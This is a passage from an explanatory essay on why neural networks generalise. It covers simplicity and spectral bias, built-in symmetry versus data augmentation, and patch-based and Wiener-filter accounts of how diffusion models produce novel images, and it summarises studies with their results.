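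Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data increase. Gradient descent's lead, measured in percentage points, does shrink as data increase. But there are also fewer mistakes left to remove, and on digits gradient descent removes a growing share of them. Its advantage shrinks by both measures only on clothing. The networks had weights of +1 or −1 and at most 600 training examples, so how much the optimiser matters in large models remains uncertain.

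### Smooth patterns first

Gradient descent also affects the order in which a network learns. Spectral bias is the tendency to fit slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones. Rahaman and colleagues, who named it in 2019, trained ReLU networks on sums of sine waves and found that the networks learned the low frequencies first.

The mathematics is clearest for very wide networks, where the remaining error can be split into separate patterns and each training step multiplies each pattern by about 1 − ηλ. η is the step size, and λ depends on the pattern, the architecture and the distribution of inputs. Smooth patterns usually have a large λ. If ηλ is 0.5 for a smooth pattern and 0.005 for a jagged one, then after ten steps only 0.1 percent of the smooth error remains, compared with 95 percent of the jagged error. So if the true function is smooth and the noise in the data is jagged,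 and training stops early, the network will have learned mostly the function.

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky used a similar effect to restore photographs in *Deep Image Prior* (2018). They gave a convolutional network with random weights a fixed block of random numbers as input, then adjusted the weights until its output resembled one damaged photograph. The network reproduced the shapes and textures of the scene before the noise, so stopping at the right moment gave a cleaner picture. To fill in missing areas, they compared the output with the photograph only at the surviving pixels.

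The network had not been trained on any other photograph, so its bias towards natural-looking images over noise must have come from the architecture and the training method, helped by regularities in the surviving parts of the picture. This is good evidence that built-in structure can suit images before any large data set is used. The optimiser also matters, because the same network will reproduce the noise too if training continues long enough.

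### Does the world supply simple problems?

None of this helps unless the true answers are of the kind that networks favour. Valle Pérez and colleagues connect the two sides with a formula. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights fit all m training examples. Suppose that training picks among the functions that fit in proportion to how often random weights produce them. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error rate ε on new examples from the same source satisfies

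−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

With 10,000 examples, two possible labels and δ set to 0.01, random weights match a random labelling with an average probability of 2^(−10,000). The formula then limits the error to about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. If the true labels suit the network well enough to raise this probability to e^(−1,000), which is still tiny, the limit drops to 9.6 percent. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference in the guarantee comes from the data.

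Goldblum and colleagues point out that real data compress well, and argue that the biases of neural networks match real problems. But a preference for simple functions helps only if the rule that assigns the labels is simple, and compressible photographs don't guarantee that. A photograph may compress well because neighbouring pixels are alike, even if the rule that separates cats from dogs is complicated.

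Sterkenburg and colleagues object that explanations based on "simplicity" rest on a hidden, unproved assumption. Classical theorems give guarantees for learners that choose from a small set of candidate functions, but they know of no theorem that gives similar guarantees because the chosen function is itself simple. Formulas such as the one above give useful limits only if the problem suits the network's bias, and that match is what needs explaining. Inferring that the world is simple from the success of networks would be circular, because the world's simplicity was supposed to explain that success.

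They consider two more modest answers. People may help to make data simple when they select, sort and standardise it, though this hardly applies to text taken in bulk from the internet. Or the match may hold only in particular fields. They discuss the philosophers Batterman and Woodward, who argue that photographs have very specific statistical patterns that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Researchers can test an answer of this kind by measuring the patterns.

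### Layered data and layered networks

Hierarchy is one candidate for such a pattern. Letters form words, which form phrases, and edges form shapes, which form objects. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) builds this structure into an artificial task, the random hierarchy model, in which researchers can count how many examples a network needs to learn it.

The model starts from a class label and replaces it with a string of s symbols, chosen from m strings that all stand for that label. It then replaces each symbol with s new symbols in the same way, and continues until there have been L levels of replacement. The final input has d = s^L symbols. The rules are random but stay fixed for the whole task. With s = 2, m = 3 and L = 3, each input has eight symbols and results from seven choices among three options, so each class has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible inputs.

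For n_c classes, the number of examples a deep convolutional network needs is roughly

P* ≈ n_c · m^L = n_c · d^(ln m / ln s).

With ten classes, s = 2, m = 8 and L = 5, each input has 32 symbols. There are 10 × 8³¹ possible inputs, or about 10²⁹, but the formula gives only 10 × 8⁵ = 327,680 training examples. The number of examples needed grows as a power of the input's length (here the third), while the number of possible inputs grows exponentially.

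A deep network needs fewer examples because it can group the equivalent strings. Since these strings stand for the same higher-level symbol, they have the same correlations with the classes. With enough examples, a network can detect these correlations and treat the strings alike, which leaves the same problem one level up, with a shorter input. A deep network can repeat this step in successive layers, but a network with a single hidden layer can't, and the number of examples it needs still grows exponentially. The explanation clearly requires both the hierarchy in the data, which provides the strings to group, and the depth that lets the network use the grouping.

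The task is artificial, so its relevance depends on whether real data are layered too. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) offers some evidence that they are. A theory based on similarly layered data predicts an abrupt change in how diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, compose their output. Favero and colleagues found this change in models of both images and text.

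### Where simplicity hurts

If networks' built-in bias towards simple functions suited every task, a bias towards more complex functions should never help. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by replacing the ReLU with activation functions learned for each task, each a chain of short line segments. A program trained a network with an activation function, then adjusted the segments to improve accuracy on held-out data. It repeated this with new starting weights each time, so that the result would suit the task rather than one particular network.

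On image classification, the learned activation functions helped very little. When the search started from a ReLU, it arrived at a smooth version of the ReLU much like one already in common use. But when the researchers trained networks to give the class as a number on a scale instead of choosing among ten options, the learned functions clearly improved accuracy, and the more complex networks did better.

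The learned functions also helped on tabular data, such as credit records, where ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees. Across 16 data sets, they closed this gap. Teney and colleagues suggest that a small change in one column of a table, such as the day of the week, may abruptly change the right answer, whereas similar images usually have the same label. The extra tuning alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because image classifiers received the same tuning and hardly improved.

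The simplicity bias can be a particular problem for out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. Suppose that every boat in the training photographs is on water. The rule "blue at the bottom means boat" is then simpler than any rule about hulls and sails, but it fails on a boat in a car park. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that we should therefore distrust simple answers to problems that have long resisted solution, even when those answers pass a test on held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

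### Why architecture still matters

A preference for simplicity that all networks share can't explain why some architectures generalise much better than others. Zhang and colleagues trained a convolutional network that did far better on new photographs than their fully connected one, although both fitted the training labels perfectly. An older convolutional network also fitted the labels perfectly, and its accuracy on new photographs was between the other two, at 76.07 percent.

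Mingard and colleagues accept this. They say simplicity answers the "first-order" question of why such flexible networks generalise at all, and they leave differences between architectures to a "second-order" question. The distinction is reasonable, but architecture also makes a large difference. Guessing would score 10 percent. The fully connected network scored 42 points above that, and the best convolutional network scored another 33 points higher. Teney and colleagues also found networks that were equally complex by their measure but differed in accuracy on photographs of house numbers.

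Part of the answer is that different architectures make different functions simple. Suppose someone scrambles the pixels of every photograph in the same way. A fully connected network starts with independent random weights for each pixel, so before training it is exactly as likely to produce a given function of the scrambled pixels as the matching function of the original ones. It therefore can't favour functions that depend on neighbouring pixels. A convolutional network does favour them, because of its locality. The bound on P(f) allows this difference because it only caps each function's probability, and two architectures can distribute their probability very differently within those limits.

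## Can data teach a symmetry that an architecture could build in?

A convolutional network has locality and equivariance to shifts built in. Equivariance is a good test of what built-in structure data can replace, because researchers can state it exactly, build it into one network, and try to teach it to a network that lacks it by training on shifted or rotated copies of the examples.

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves something unchanged, such as a 90-degree turn of a square, which leaves its outline the same. The turns of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a symmetry group. Any two of them done in a row equal a turn in the set, and each can be undone by a turn in the set. This group has four members, while the group of all rotations in space is infinite.

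A network f is equivariant to a group if, for every input x and every member g of the group,

f(g·x) = g·f(x).

A network is equivariant if transforming the input and then running the network gives the same result as running the network and then transforming the output. For example, if a network marks the pixels in a photograph that belong to a cat, and the cat moves three pixels to the right, the marks should too. Rotation is another such transformation. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks to predict the forces on the atoms in a molecule. When the molecule turns, the force on each atom turns with it. The molecule's energy does not change, which is a special case of equivariance called invariance.

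### Equal error in every orientation

Suppose that the true rule T has the same symmetry as the network, so that T(g·x) = g·T(x), and that g is a rotation. The size of the network's error on a rotated input is then

‖f(g·x) − T(g·x)‖ = ‖g·f(x) − g·T(x)‖ = ‖g·(f(x) − T(x))‖ = ‖f(x) − T(x)‖.

The first step uses the two symmetries. The second holds because rotating two arrows and then subtracting them gives the same result as subtracting them and then rotating. The third holds because rotation doesn't change an arrow's length. For instance, if the true force is (3, 0) and the network predicts (3, 1), the error is 1. After a quarter turn, the true force is (0, 3), the prediction is (−1, 3), and the error is still 1. So even if the network was trained on only a few orientations, it is exactly as accurate in all the others.

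Equivariance makes a network's error the same in every orientation, but it doesn't make the error small. The proof doesn't depend on the weights, so it also applies to an untrained network that performs badly.

Wang (2026) tested this in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, a small, single-author study run on a laptop. Networks trained on a limited range of orientations learned to predict the next state of either a simulated block on a flat surface or a cloud of points in three dimensions. For the equivariant networks, the error outside that range was 1.00 times the error inside it, as the proof requires. For larger, ordinary networks, the ratio was typically 12.7 in two dimensions and 17.2 in three.

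The next table shows results from a version of the three-dimensional task in which all the training examples lay within a quarter turn. A model that always predicted no change would have an error of 1.

| Training examples | Equivariant network, any orientation | Ordinary network, trained orientations | Ordinary network, random orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 2.03 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.66 |
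| 512 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 3.15 |

With 512 examples, the ordinary network had half the equivariant network's error in the trained orientations but seven times the equivariant network's error in random ones. The equivariant network's error of 0.43 was only moderately good.

In a separate set of runs, the ordinary networks' error was 67 times as high outside the trained range as inside it in two dimensions, and 951 times as high in three. When Wang augmented the training data with copies of the examples rotated through every orientation, these ratios dropped to 1.06 and 1.46.

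Wang built the artificial three-dimensional worlds from the same kinds of equivariant component as the equivariant network, which probably made the worlds easier for that network to learn. But the same pattern appeared on recordings of a real robot arm, where an ordinary network did about 11 times worse in new orientations and the equivariant network's error stayed the same.

### How many examples a symmetry saves

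If a symmetry group has n members, an equivariant network learns about n inputs from each training example. In theory, it should therefore need about 1/n as many examples as a network without the built-in symmetry. Mathematicians have proved results of this kind for models simpler than ordinary neural networks, so experiments have to test whether the prediction holds for ordinary networks.

*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026), another small, single-author study, used a task in which n can be any whole number. Each input is a point on a flat ring, which is divided like a flower into n petals, where the label is 1, and n gaps, where it is 0. Rotating the ring by 1/n of a full turn moves each petal onto the next and leaves every label unchanged. The equivariant network feeds all n rotated copies of a point through the same small network and averages the outputs.

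With 12 petals, the equivariant network reached 80 percent accuracy with 400 examples, while an unconstrained network of the same size needed 6,400. That is 16 times as many, compared with a predicted 12. The training sets doubled in size at each step, so the measured ratio could only be a power of two. The evidence for the general rule is weaker than this example suggests. When Adly allowed for random variation between training runs, the results were compatible with a ratio that doesn't grow with the size of the symmetry group, and a repeat with more closely spaced training set sizes was inconclusive.

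As a control, Adly also built a network with the wrong symmetry. It averaged over as many copies of each point as the network with the right symmetry, but turned them by 0.7 times the correct angle, which mixed petals with gaps. As the number of petals rose, the number of examples needed grew much faster for the control than for the network with the right symmetry. Both networks were equally constrained and did the same amount of computation, so the benefit comes from matching the symmetry to the task. Adly concludes that the wrong symmetry is worse than none. The best estimate supports this, but the margin of error is wide enough that there may be no difference.

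A built-in symmetry can also do harm by discarding a useful clue. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) note that a network that ignores rotation will struggle to tell a handwritten 6 from a 9. They trained a classifier to distinguish the original examples in a data set from randomly rotated copies, which would be impossible if the objects had no preferred orientation. Several standard collections of molecules and three-dimensional objects had strong preferred orientations. Equivariant methods still helped on some of these collections but not on others, particularly where orientation helped to predict the label. A test set with the same preferred orientations as the training set also can't show the main advantage of equivariance, because it contains few new orientations.

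### What rotated copies teach

Adly's study included an ordinary network trained on all n rotated copies of every example. Given a single copy of each test point, it never reached 80 percent accuracy with four or more petals. But when it averaged its outputs over all n copies during testing as well, it matched the equivariant network exactly, because the two were then performing the same computation. (This identity depends on the simple design, in which the averaging happens only at the output.)

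A single network trained with data augmentation generally learns a symmetry only approximately. Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe earlier proofs that augmentation produces exact equivariance in the average over networks with different random initial weights. Averaging the outputs of many networks approaches exact equivariance but takes a lot of computation.

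Some architectures learn symmetries from augmentation much more easily than others. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify point clouds, using a limited number of transformed copies of each. The transformers learned to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of scale fairly easily. They had more trouble with combinations of these, and the most trouble with stretches and shears that change angles.

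The researchers then trained networks on small transformations and tested them on larger ones. The transformers still recognised most of the objects, but DeepSets, a simpler architecture that processes each point separately before pooling the results, did little better than guessing under larger shifts. Both had trained with the same kind of augmentation, so the difference came from the architecture.

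The trained transformers offer a clue to why. A transformer can base its relevance scores on dot products between pairs of points, and rotating both points leaves their dot product unchanged. For example, the dot product of (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. A quarter turn moves the points to (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), whose dot product is also 5. In transformers trained on rotated copies, the scores hardly changed as an object turned. Transformers trained on shifted copies put most of each point's weight on a single landmark point, then appeared to subtract that point's position from the others, leaving only relative positions, which a shift doesn't affect.

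Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest that augmentation has worked well with transformers in science partly because the architecture happens to suit the most common physical symmetries. If so, a transformer's success with augmentation comes from its architecture as well as its data. The evidence comes from small networks and point clouds, and the researchers did not alter the mechanisms they found in a full transformer to confirm that its answers depend on them.

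### Equivariance with more computing power

A built-in symmetry might matter less once an ordinary network has enough data and computing power to learn it. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* with simulated scenes of three to ten rigid objects falling and colliding. A network had to predict the objects' positions at one moment from their positions at two others. The researchers compared a standard transformer with a similar one that is equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections. Training used between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual arithmetic steps.

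First, the equivariant transformer needed less data than the standard one, but data augmentation could close this gap. The standard transformer did as well as the equivariant one when it trained for thousands of passes over a small data set, with newly transformed copies on each pass.

Second, the equivariant transformer did better at every computing budget, even with practically unlimited data. Its loss was about half as high throughout. If C is the number of FLOPs, the best achievable losses were approximately

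standard: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236.

These formulas give the equivariant transformer a 2.3-fold advantage at 10¹⁶ FLOPs and a 1.8-fold advantage at 10¹⁹. Extrapolated, they would meet at around 10²⁷ FLOPs, but the margins of error on the two exponents overlap, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap is shrinking. Brehmer and colleagues make no claim about larger compute budgets, and note that the largest language models of the time used about 10²⁵ FLOPs.

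Third, the best use of extra computing power differed between the two transformers. According to the fitted formulas, the best way to use ten times as much computing power is to make the standard transformer about twice as large and train it on five times as much data, but to make the equivariant one nearly five times as large and train it on twice as much data.

The study covered one task and measured compute in theoretical operations rather than training time. Two networks with the same operation count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten, and the equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently.

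Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time as well as operations, and found a larger benefit. They trained four architectures on up to 34 million molecular examples. Those with more symmetry built in improved faster as computing power increased, so the gap widened. Penalising asymmetric predictions in an ordinary network's loss did not give the same benefit. The four architectures also differ in other ways, such as how many atoms can interact at each step, so symmetry may not explain the whole difference. A cleaner comparison varied only the angular detail of the features in one equivariant architecture, and more detail again brought faster improvement.

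AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had equivariance built in. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended the system to other biological molecules. According to Santos-Escriche and colleagues, this version replaced built-in equivariance with augmentation. AlphaFold 2 described each building block of a protein by its own frame of reference and a set of angles, whereas AlphaFold 3 works directly on the coordinates of the atoms, as *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* explains. AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading scientific system can do without built-in equivariance. But the two versions differ in many other ways, including the use of a diffusion model, so comparing them doesn't show that equivariance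 would have been useless.

In 2026, Dong and colleagues described the choice between built-in equivariance and data augmentation as still debated. Controlled comparisons favour built-in equivariance when the symmetry is exact and computing budgets are equal, but these comparisons use far less computing power than the largest models do. Augmentation is easier to add to an existing architecture, and it often comes close enough in practice.

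### From convolution to vision transformers

Convolutional networks were inspired by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual system, where individual cells respond to small regions of what an animal sees. These networks dominated computer vision after one won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin in 2012.

In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and can combine information from any of them from the first layer. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. When trained first on about 300 million photographs, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks. The value of built-in convolution therefore depended on the amount of data. Later work weakened this contrast. Stronger augmentation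 helped vision transformers do well with ImageNet alone, and in 2022 convolutional networks with a modernised design caught up with transformers. The vision transformer also has some built-in structure, since it keeps the pixels of each patch together and processes all patches with the same weights.

A fully connected network has much less structure, but it can still develop something like convolution. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained one with 100 hidden units on artificial 28-by-28-pixel images of random light and dark patterns with sharp edges. The network learned to tell finer patterns from coarser ones with more than 98 percent accuracy. About half the hidden units developed large weights in only one small region of the image. In further runs, these regions together covered the whole image, and the weights within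 them resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

The researchers then changed only the images, replacing the sharp-edged ones with blurry ones that had the same correlations between pairs of pixels. The network's accuracy was only slightly lower, but no local filters appeared. Correlation between nearby pixels was therefore not enough to produce them. The filters depended on patterns involving several pixels at once. Sharp edges create such patterns, which are also typical of natural images.

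This is strong evidence that data can produce locality, because a fully connected network starts with no preference for neighbouring pixels. But the network needed favourable conditions. In the first experiment, every training step used new images, and a run with a fixed training set used 40 million images of only 20 by 20 pixels. Ingrosso and Goldt note that earlier attempts to get convolution from an ordinary fully connected classifier had failed without specially designed constraints. The filters their network learned are also only approximate copies of one another, so the network is not guaranteed to be exactly equivariant.

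### The Bitter Lesson and missing orientations

The history of vision transformers fits an argument that the computer scientist Richard Sutton made in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. As Ngo and Ravanbakhsh summarise it, attempts to build in assumptions often lose in the long run because larger models can learn the same structure. Wang's results in the trained orientations agree with this, since the ordinary network did better there once it had enough examples.

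The argument is much weaker when the data never include some orientations. Wang trained ordinary networks more thoroughly on increasing numbers of examples, all oriented within the same quarter turn. Their error across all orientations fell up to about 2,000 examples, then rose from 0.59 to 0.96 by 8,192. When the training data included copies rotated through every orientation, the error kept falling and eventually dropped below the equivariant network's.

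A large collection of photographs may already show objects in many orientations, because people photograph things from many angles. Where it doesn't, an engineer has to rotate the examples. This requires knowing that rotating the input should rotate the answer to match, which is the same knowledge needed to build the symmetry into the architecture. Augmentation adds knowledge to the data that the original observations did not contain.

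The built-in assumption of symmetry can also be wrong. Wang added an effect that always acted along one fixed direction, as gravity does, so the simulated world was no longer symmetric. The equivariant network could not represent this effect. With 512 examples, the ordinary network's error across all orientations was about five times the equivariant network's in the symmetric world (2.25 against 0.44), but only slightly higher in the least symmetric world (0.94 against 0.84), a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

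## Why do image generators make new images: convolution or pixel correlations?

Image generators let us test the two explanations more directly, because researchers have found formulas that predict, pixel by pixel, which picture a trained network will produce. One formula starts from the locality and equivariance of convolutional networks, and another from the correlations between pixels in the training images.

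### From noise to a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program takes an image x from the training set and mixes it with random noise:

y = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε.

Here ε contains a random number for each pixel, drawn from the standard normal distribution, and the number a sets how much of the image remains. At a = 1, y is the clean image, and at a = 0 it is pure noise. The network receives y and a and estimates x. Its loss is the squared difference between this estimate and the true image, averaged over images, noise levels and draws of noise.

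To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network on it. The network's first guess is a blur close to the average training image. The program works out what the noise would have to be if this guess were right, then mixes the guess and that noise again with a slightly larger a. The result is a slightly less noisy picture, which goes back into the network. After ten to a few hundred such steps, no noise remains. Most of the experiments below use a version in which all the randomness is in the starting noise, so a given network always turns the same noise into the same picture. Researchers can therefore give a network and a formula the same noise and compare the results.

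### Why a perfect denoiser copies

Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of those images, each weighted by its probability. If the only candidates are the N images in the training set, the best possible guess, known as the ideal denoiser, is

D(y) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N,

where the weights add up to 1 and each w_i is proportional to

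exp(−‖y − √a · x_i‖² / 2(1 − a)).

The double bars stand for distance, so training images that resemble the noisy picture get more weight. Suppose the squared distances to two training images are 4 and 5. The closer image gets 2.7 times the weight of the other when the noise variance, 1 − a, is 0.5, and about 22,000 times the weight when it is 0.05.

This creates a feedback loop. A picture slightly closer to one training image moves towards it, which raises that image's weight and pulls the picture closer still, until by the last step the picture is a copy. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) generated pictures with the ideal denoiser for five data sets, and the pictures' average distance from the nearest training image was zero in every case.

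They also added a little noise to photographs that were not in the training set. A trained network removed the noise and kept most of the photograph, but the ideal denoiser replaced the photograph with the nearest training image. These inputs are out-of-distribution because adding a little noise to a training image will practically never produce them, so the training data put almost no direct constraint on what a network does with them.

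A classifier can fit its training labels perfectly and still do well on new photographs. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, stress that a diffusion model that reached the lowest possible training loss would, by contrast, produce nothing new. A diffusion model can therefore be original only if it falls short of its training objective, and it must do so in a useful way, since a model that output pure noise would also be original.

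### A mosaic of patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2025) proposed in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that convolution prevents networks from matching the ideal denoiser. They worked out the best denoiser that is both local and equivariant to shifts.

The total squared error is a sum over pixels, so one can look for the best rule for each output pixel separately. Locality limits that rule to a square patch of the noisy picture around the pixel. The best guess is still a weighted average, but the weights can depend only on how well the patches match. Equivariance requires the same rule at every position, which has the same effect as adding every shifted copy of every image to the training set. The noisy patch therefore competes for matches among patches from all positions in all training images. If p is a training patch and c_p is the pixel at its centre, the guess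 for one pixel is

D = sum over all p of w_p · c_p, with w_p proportional to exp(−‖y_patch − √a · p‖² / 2(1 − a)).

Kamb and Ganguli state the result in terms of the score, which is the direction of change that raises the noisy picture's probability fastest. At each pixel, the score is (√a · D − y) / (1 − a), so a formula for D gives one for the score, and vice versa.

A model with equivariance alone could generate only shifted copies of training images. With locality alone, it could take distant parts of a picture from different training images, but each part would have to stay in its original position. With both, it can put any patch anywhere, producing a mosaic in which every pixel equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

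Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of three by three pixels. The ideal denoiser can produce only those two images, while the local one can produce any pattern in which every pixel matches the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Vertical stripes two pixels wide qualify, because a black pixel's patch contains six black pixels and three white. Stripes one pixel wide do not, because the patch contains three black pixels and six white. The number of valid patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

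Kamb and Ganguli compared the formula with small convolutional networks on four data sets. The table gives the median r² over 100 starting noises. r² measures pixel-by-pixel agreement and equals 1 when two pictures are identical. The ResNet here has eight layers, and each output pixel can depend on at most 17 by 17 input pixels. A U-Net shrinks the image and then enlarges it, so an output pixel can depend on the whole image. Attention, the method transformers use, lets a network draw on information from any position.

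| Network and images | Local and equivariant | Local only | Ideal denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| ResNet, clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| ResNet, varied photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| ResNet, faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| U-Net, faces (CelebA) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| U-Net with attention, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

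These predictions are very good for a formula that involves no training. The formula also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere. The formula matches networks with attention less closely, and these networks often seem to produce a coherent object where the formula produces a patchwork.

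The row for the U-Net on faces suggests that the data matter too. Eyes and mouths are in nearly the same place in every CelebA photograph, so position is a useful clue. The U-Net can get a pixel's position from the edges of the image, and the formula without equivariance predicts its outputs better than the formula with equivariance does. On the other three data sets, the same architecture behaved more as if position didn't matter.

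The formula also needs the width of the patch at each noise level, which the theory does not supply. Kamb and Ganguli measured this width from the trained networks and say they cannot predict it in advance. It shrinks from a large part of the image at high noise to three pixels at the end. Neither architecture requires the patch to shrink. The ResNet could use 17 by 17 pixels at every step, and the U-Net could always use the whole image. So something other than the architecture must determine how much of the available width the network uses.

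### The best linear denoiser

Lukoianov and colleagues argue that the missing factor is correlation between pixels. They start from the Wiener filter, a method from the 1940s. It is the best linear denoiser, where linear means that each output pixel is a fixed weighted sum of the noisy pixels, and its definition does not involve convolution or the distance between pixels.

Suppose that an image has only two pixels, each measured relative to its average. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Noise with a variance of 1 is added to both. One can describe any such image by how far the two pixels move together and how far they move apart. Moving together has a variance of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and moving apart has a variance of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The Wiener filter multiplies each pattern by

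variance of the pattern / (variance of the pattern + variance of the noise).

This gives 1.8 / 2.8 = 0.64 for moving together and 0.2 / 1.2 = 0.17 for moving apart. The filter keeps most of the first pattern, which is mostly signal, and discards most of the second, which is mostly noise. To estimate each original pixel, the filter weights that pixel by half the sum of these two numbers and its neighbour by half their difference.

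| Correlation | Noise variance | Weight on the pixel itself | Weight on its neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

A neighbouring pixel helps to estimate a pixel only if the two are correlated. For a whole image, the filter's weights are C(C + σ²I)⁻¹, where C is the table of variances and correlations between all pixels (the covariance matrix), σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. In varied photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated, which widens the filter, but distant pixels are much less correlated, which keeps it local.

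The last row of the table shows that the filter narrows as the noise decreases, because estimating a nearly clean pixel takes little information from its neighbours. Kamb and Ganguli had to measure this same shrinkage.

### Changing the images and keeping the network

Lukoianov and colleagues measured which input pixels affect a given output pixel in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the pattern was much the same for a U-Net, a diffusion transformer and the Wiener filter. The transformer can draw on any part of the image, so convolution can't be the reason for its local pattern. (As in a vision transformer, its patches do build in a little locality.)

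On photographs of centred faces, the patterns were different, although the architecture was still a U-Net. A pixel near one eye depended on an irregular set of places that included the other eye, and a pixel in the middle of the face had yet another pattern.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that changed the training data. The researchers added a letter W to every CIFAR-10 photograph, always in the same place but each time in a random colour. This left the average image unchanged but made all the pixels in the W vary together. They then trained a U-Net from scratch on these images. At the lower noise levels, the input pixels that affected its output formed a W. Because only the images had changed, the data must have caused the new pattern. The U-Net could learn it only because its architecture allows distant pixels to interact. The ResNet's 17-pixel limit would have prevented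 it from using any part of the letter outside its window.

Lukoianov and colleagues then replaced the square patches in Kamb and Ganguli's formula. For each output pixel, they used the input pixels whose Wiener weight was at least 2 percent of the largest. They also dropped equivariance because they found it did not help. The next table gives the r² between several predictions and the output of a trained U-Net without attention. A negative value means the prediction is worse than a uniform image of the right average brightness.

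| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA-HQ) | Digits (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second U-Net with different initial weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The Wiener filter, which uses only the average image and the correlations between pairs of pixels, did better than square patches on all three data sets. However, Kamb and Ganguli's formula scored far lower here than in their own experiments. The two groups trained different networks, and Kamb and Ganguli deliberately left out normalisation layers, which can carry information across the whole image. Their formula therefore seems to be more accurate for strictly convolutional networks than for less restricted ones.

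The new formula also has a setting, the 2 percent threshold. When Lukoianov and colleagues varied it, the r² on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.40 to 0.77. No formula came close to the second U-Net, so trained networks must also use patterns that correlations between pairs of pixels don't capture.

### Both accounts in one formula

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, showed that both formulas are versions of a more general one. It gives every input pixel j an importance q_j when comparing the noisy picture with a training image x, whose weight is then proportional to

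exp(−[sum over j of q_j (y_j − √a · x_j)²] / 2(1 − a)).

Each output pixel has its own set of importances, q_j. If every q_j is 1, the formula is the ideal denoiser. If q_j is 1 inside a square and 0 outside it, and the comparison includes shifted copies of the training images, it is Kamb and Ganguli's formula. If q_j is 1 where the Wiener weight is large enough and 0 elsewhere, it is Lukoianov and colleagues' formula. In the last two accounts, a network compares parts of pictures, but the accounts differ in what determines the parts.

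Niedoba and colleagues tested all of them on the same 1,000 starting noises. On CIFAR-10, the Wiener filter had an r² of 0.72, Lukoianov and colleagues' formula 0.69 and Kamb and Ganguli's 0.66, while a second network scored 0.93. Lukoianov and colleagues' formula had the lowest average squared error of the three. But on pictures of animal faces, its r² was only 0.38, compared with 0.60 for square patches without equivariance and 0.68 for the Wiener filter. Choosing the patches from the data therefore does not always predict a network better than using square ones.

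The r² of a related patch formula on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.67 to 0.73 when the importances could take any positive value and were adjusted to imitate a trained network. Extra artificial training images raised it to 0.76. Because the importances were fitted to the network, they can't explain why the network has them.

The same study gives some evidence about equivariance. Adding shifted copies of the training images improved the predictions at low noise, but not consistently at higher noise, where the relevant patches are larger. A possible reason is that a small patch of texture is still plausible when shifted, while a large part of an object may not be.

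### Different architectures, nearly the same picture

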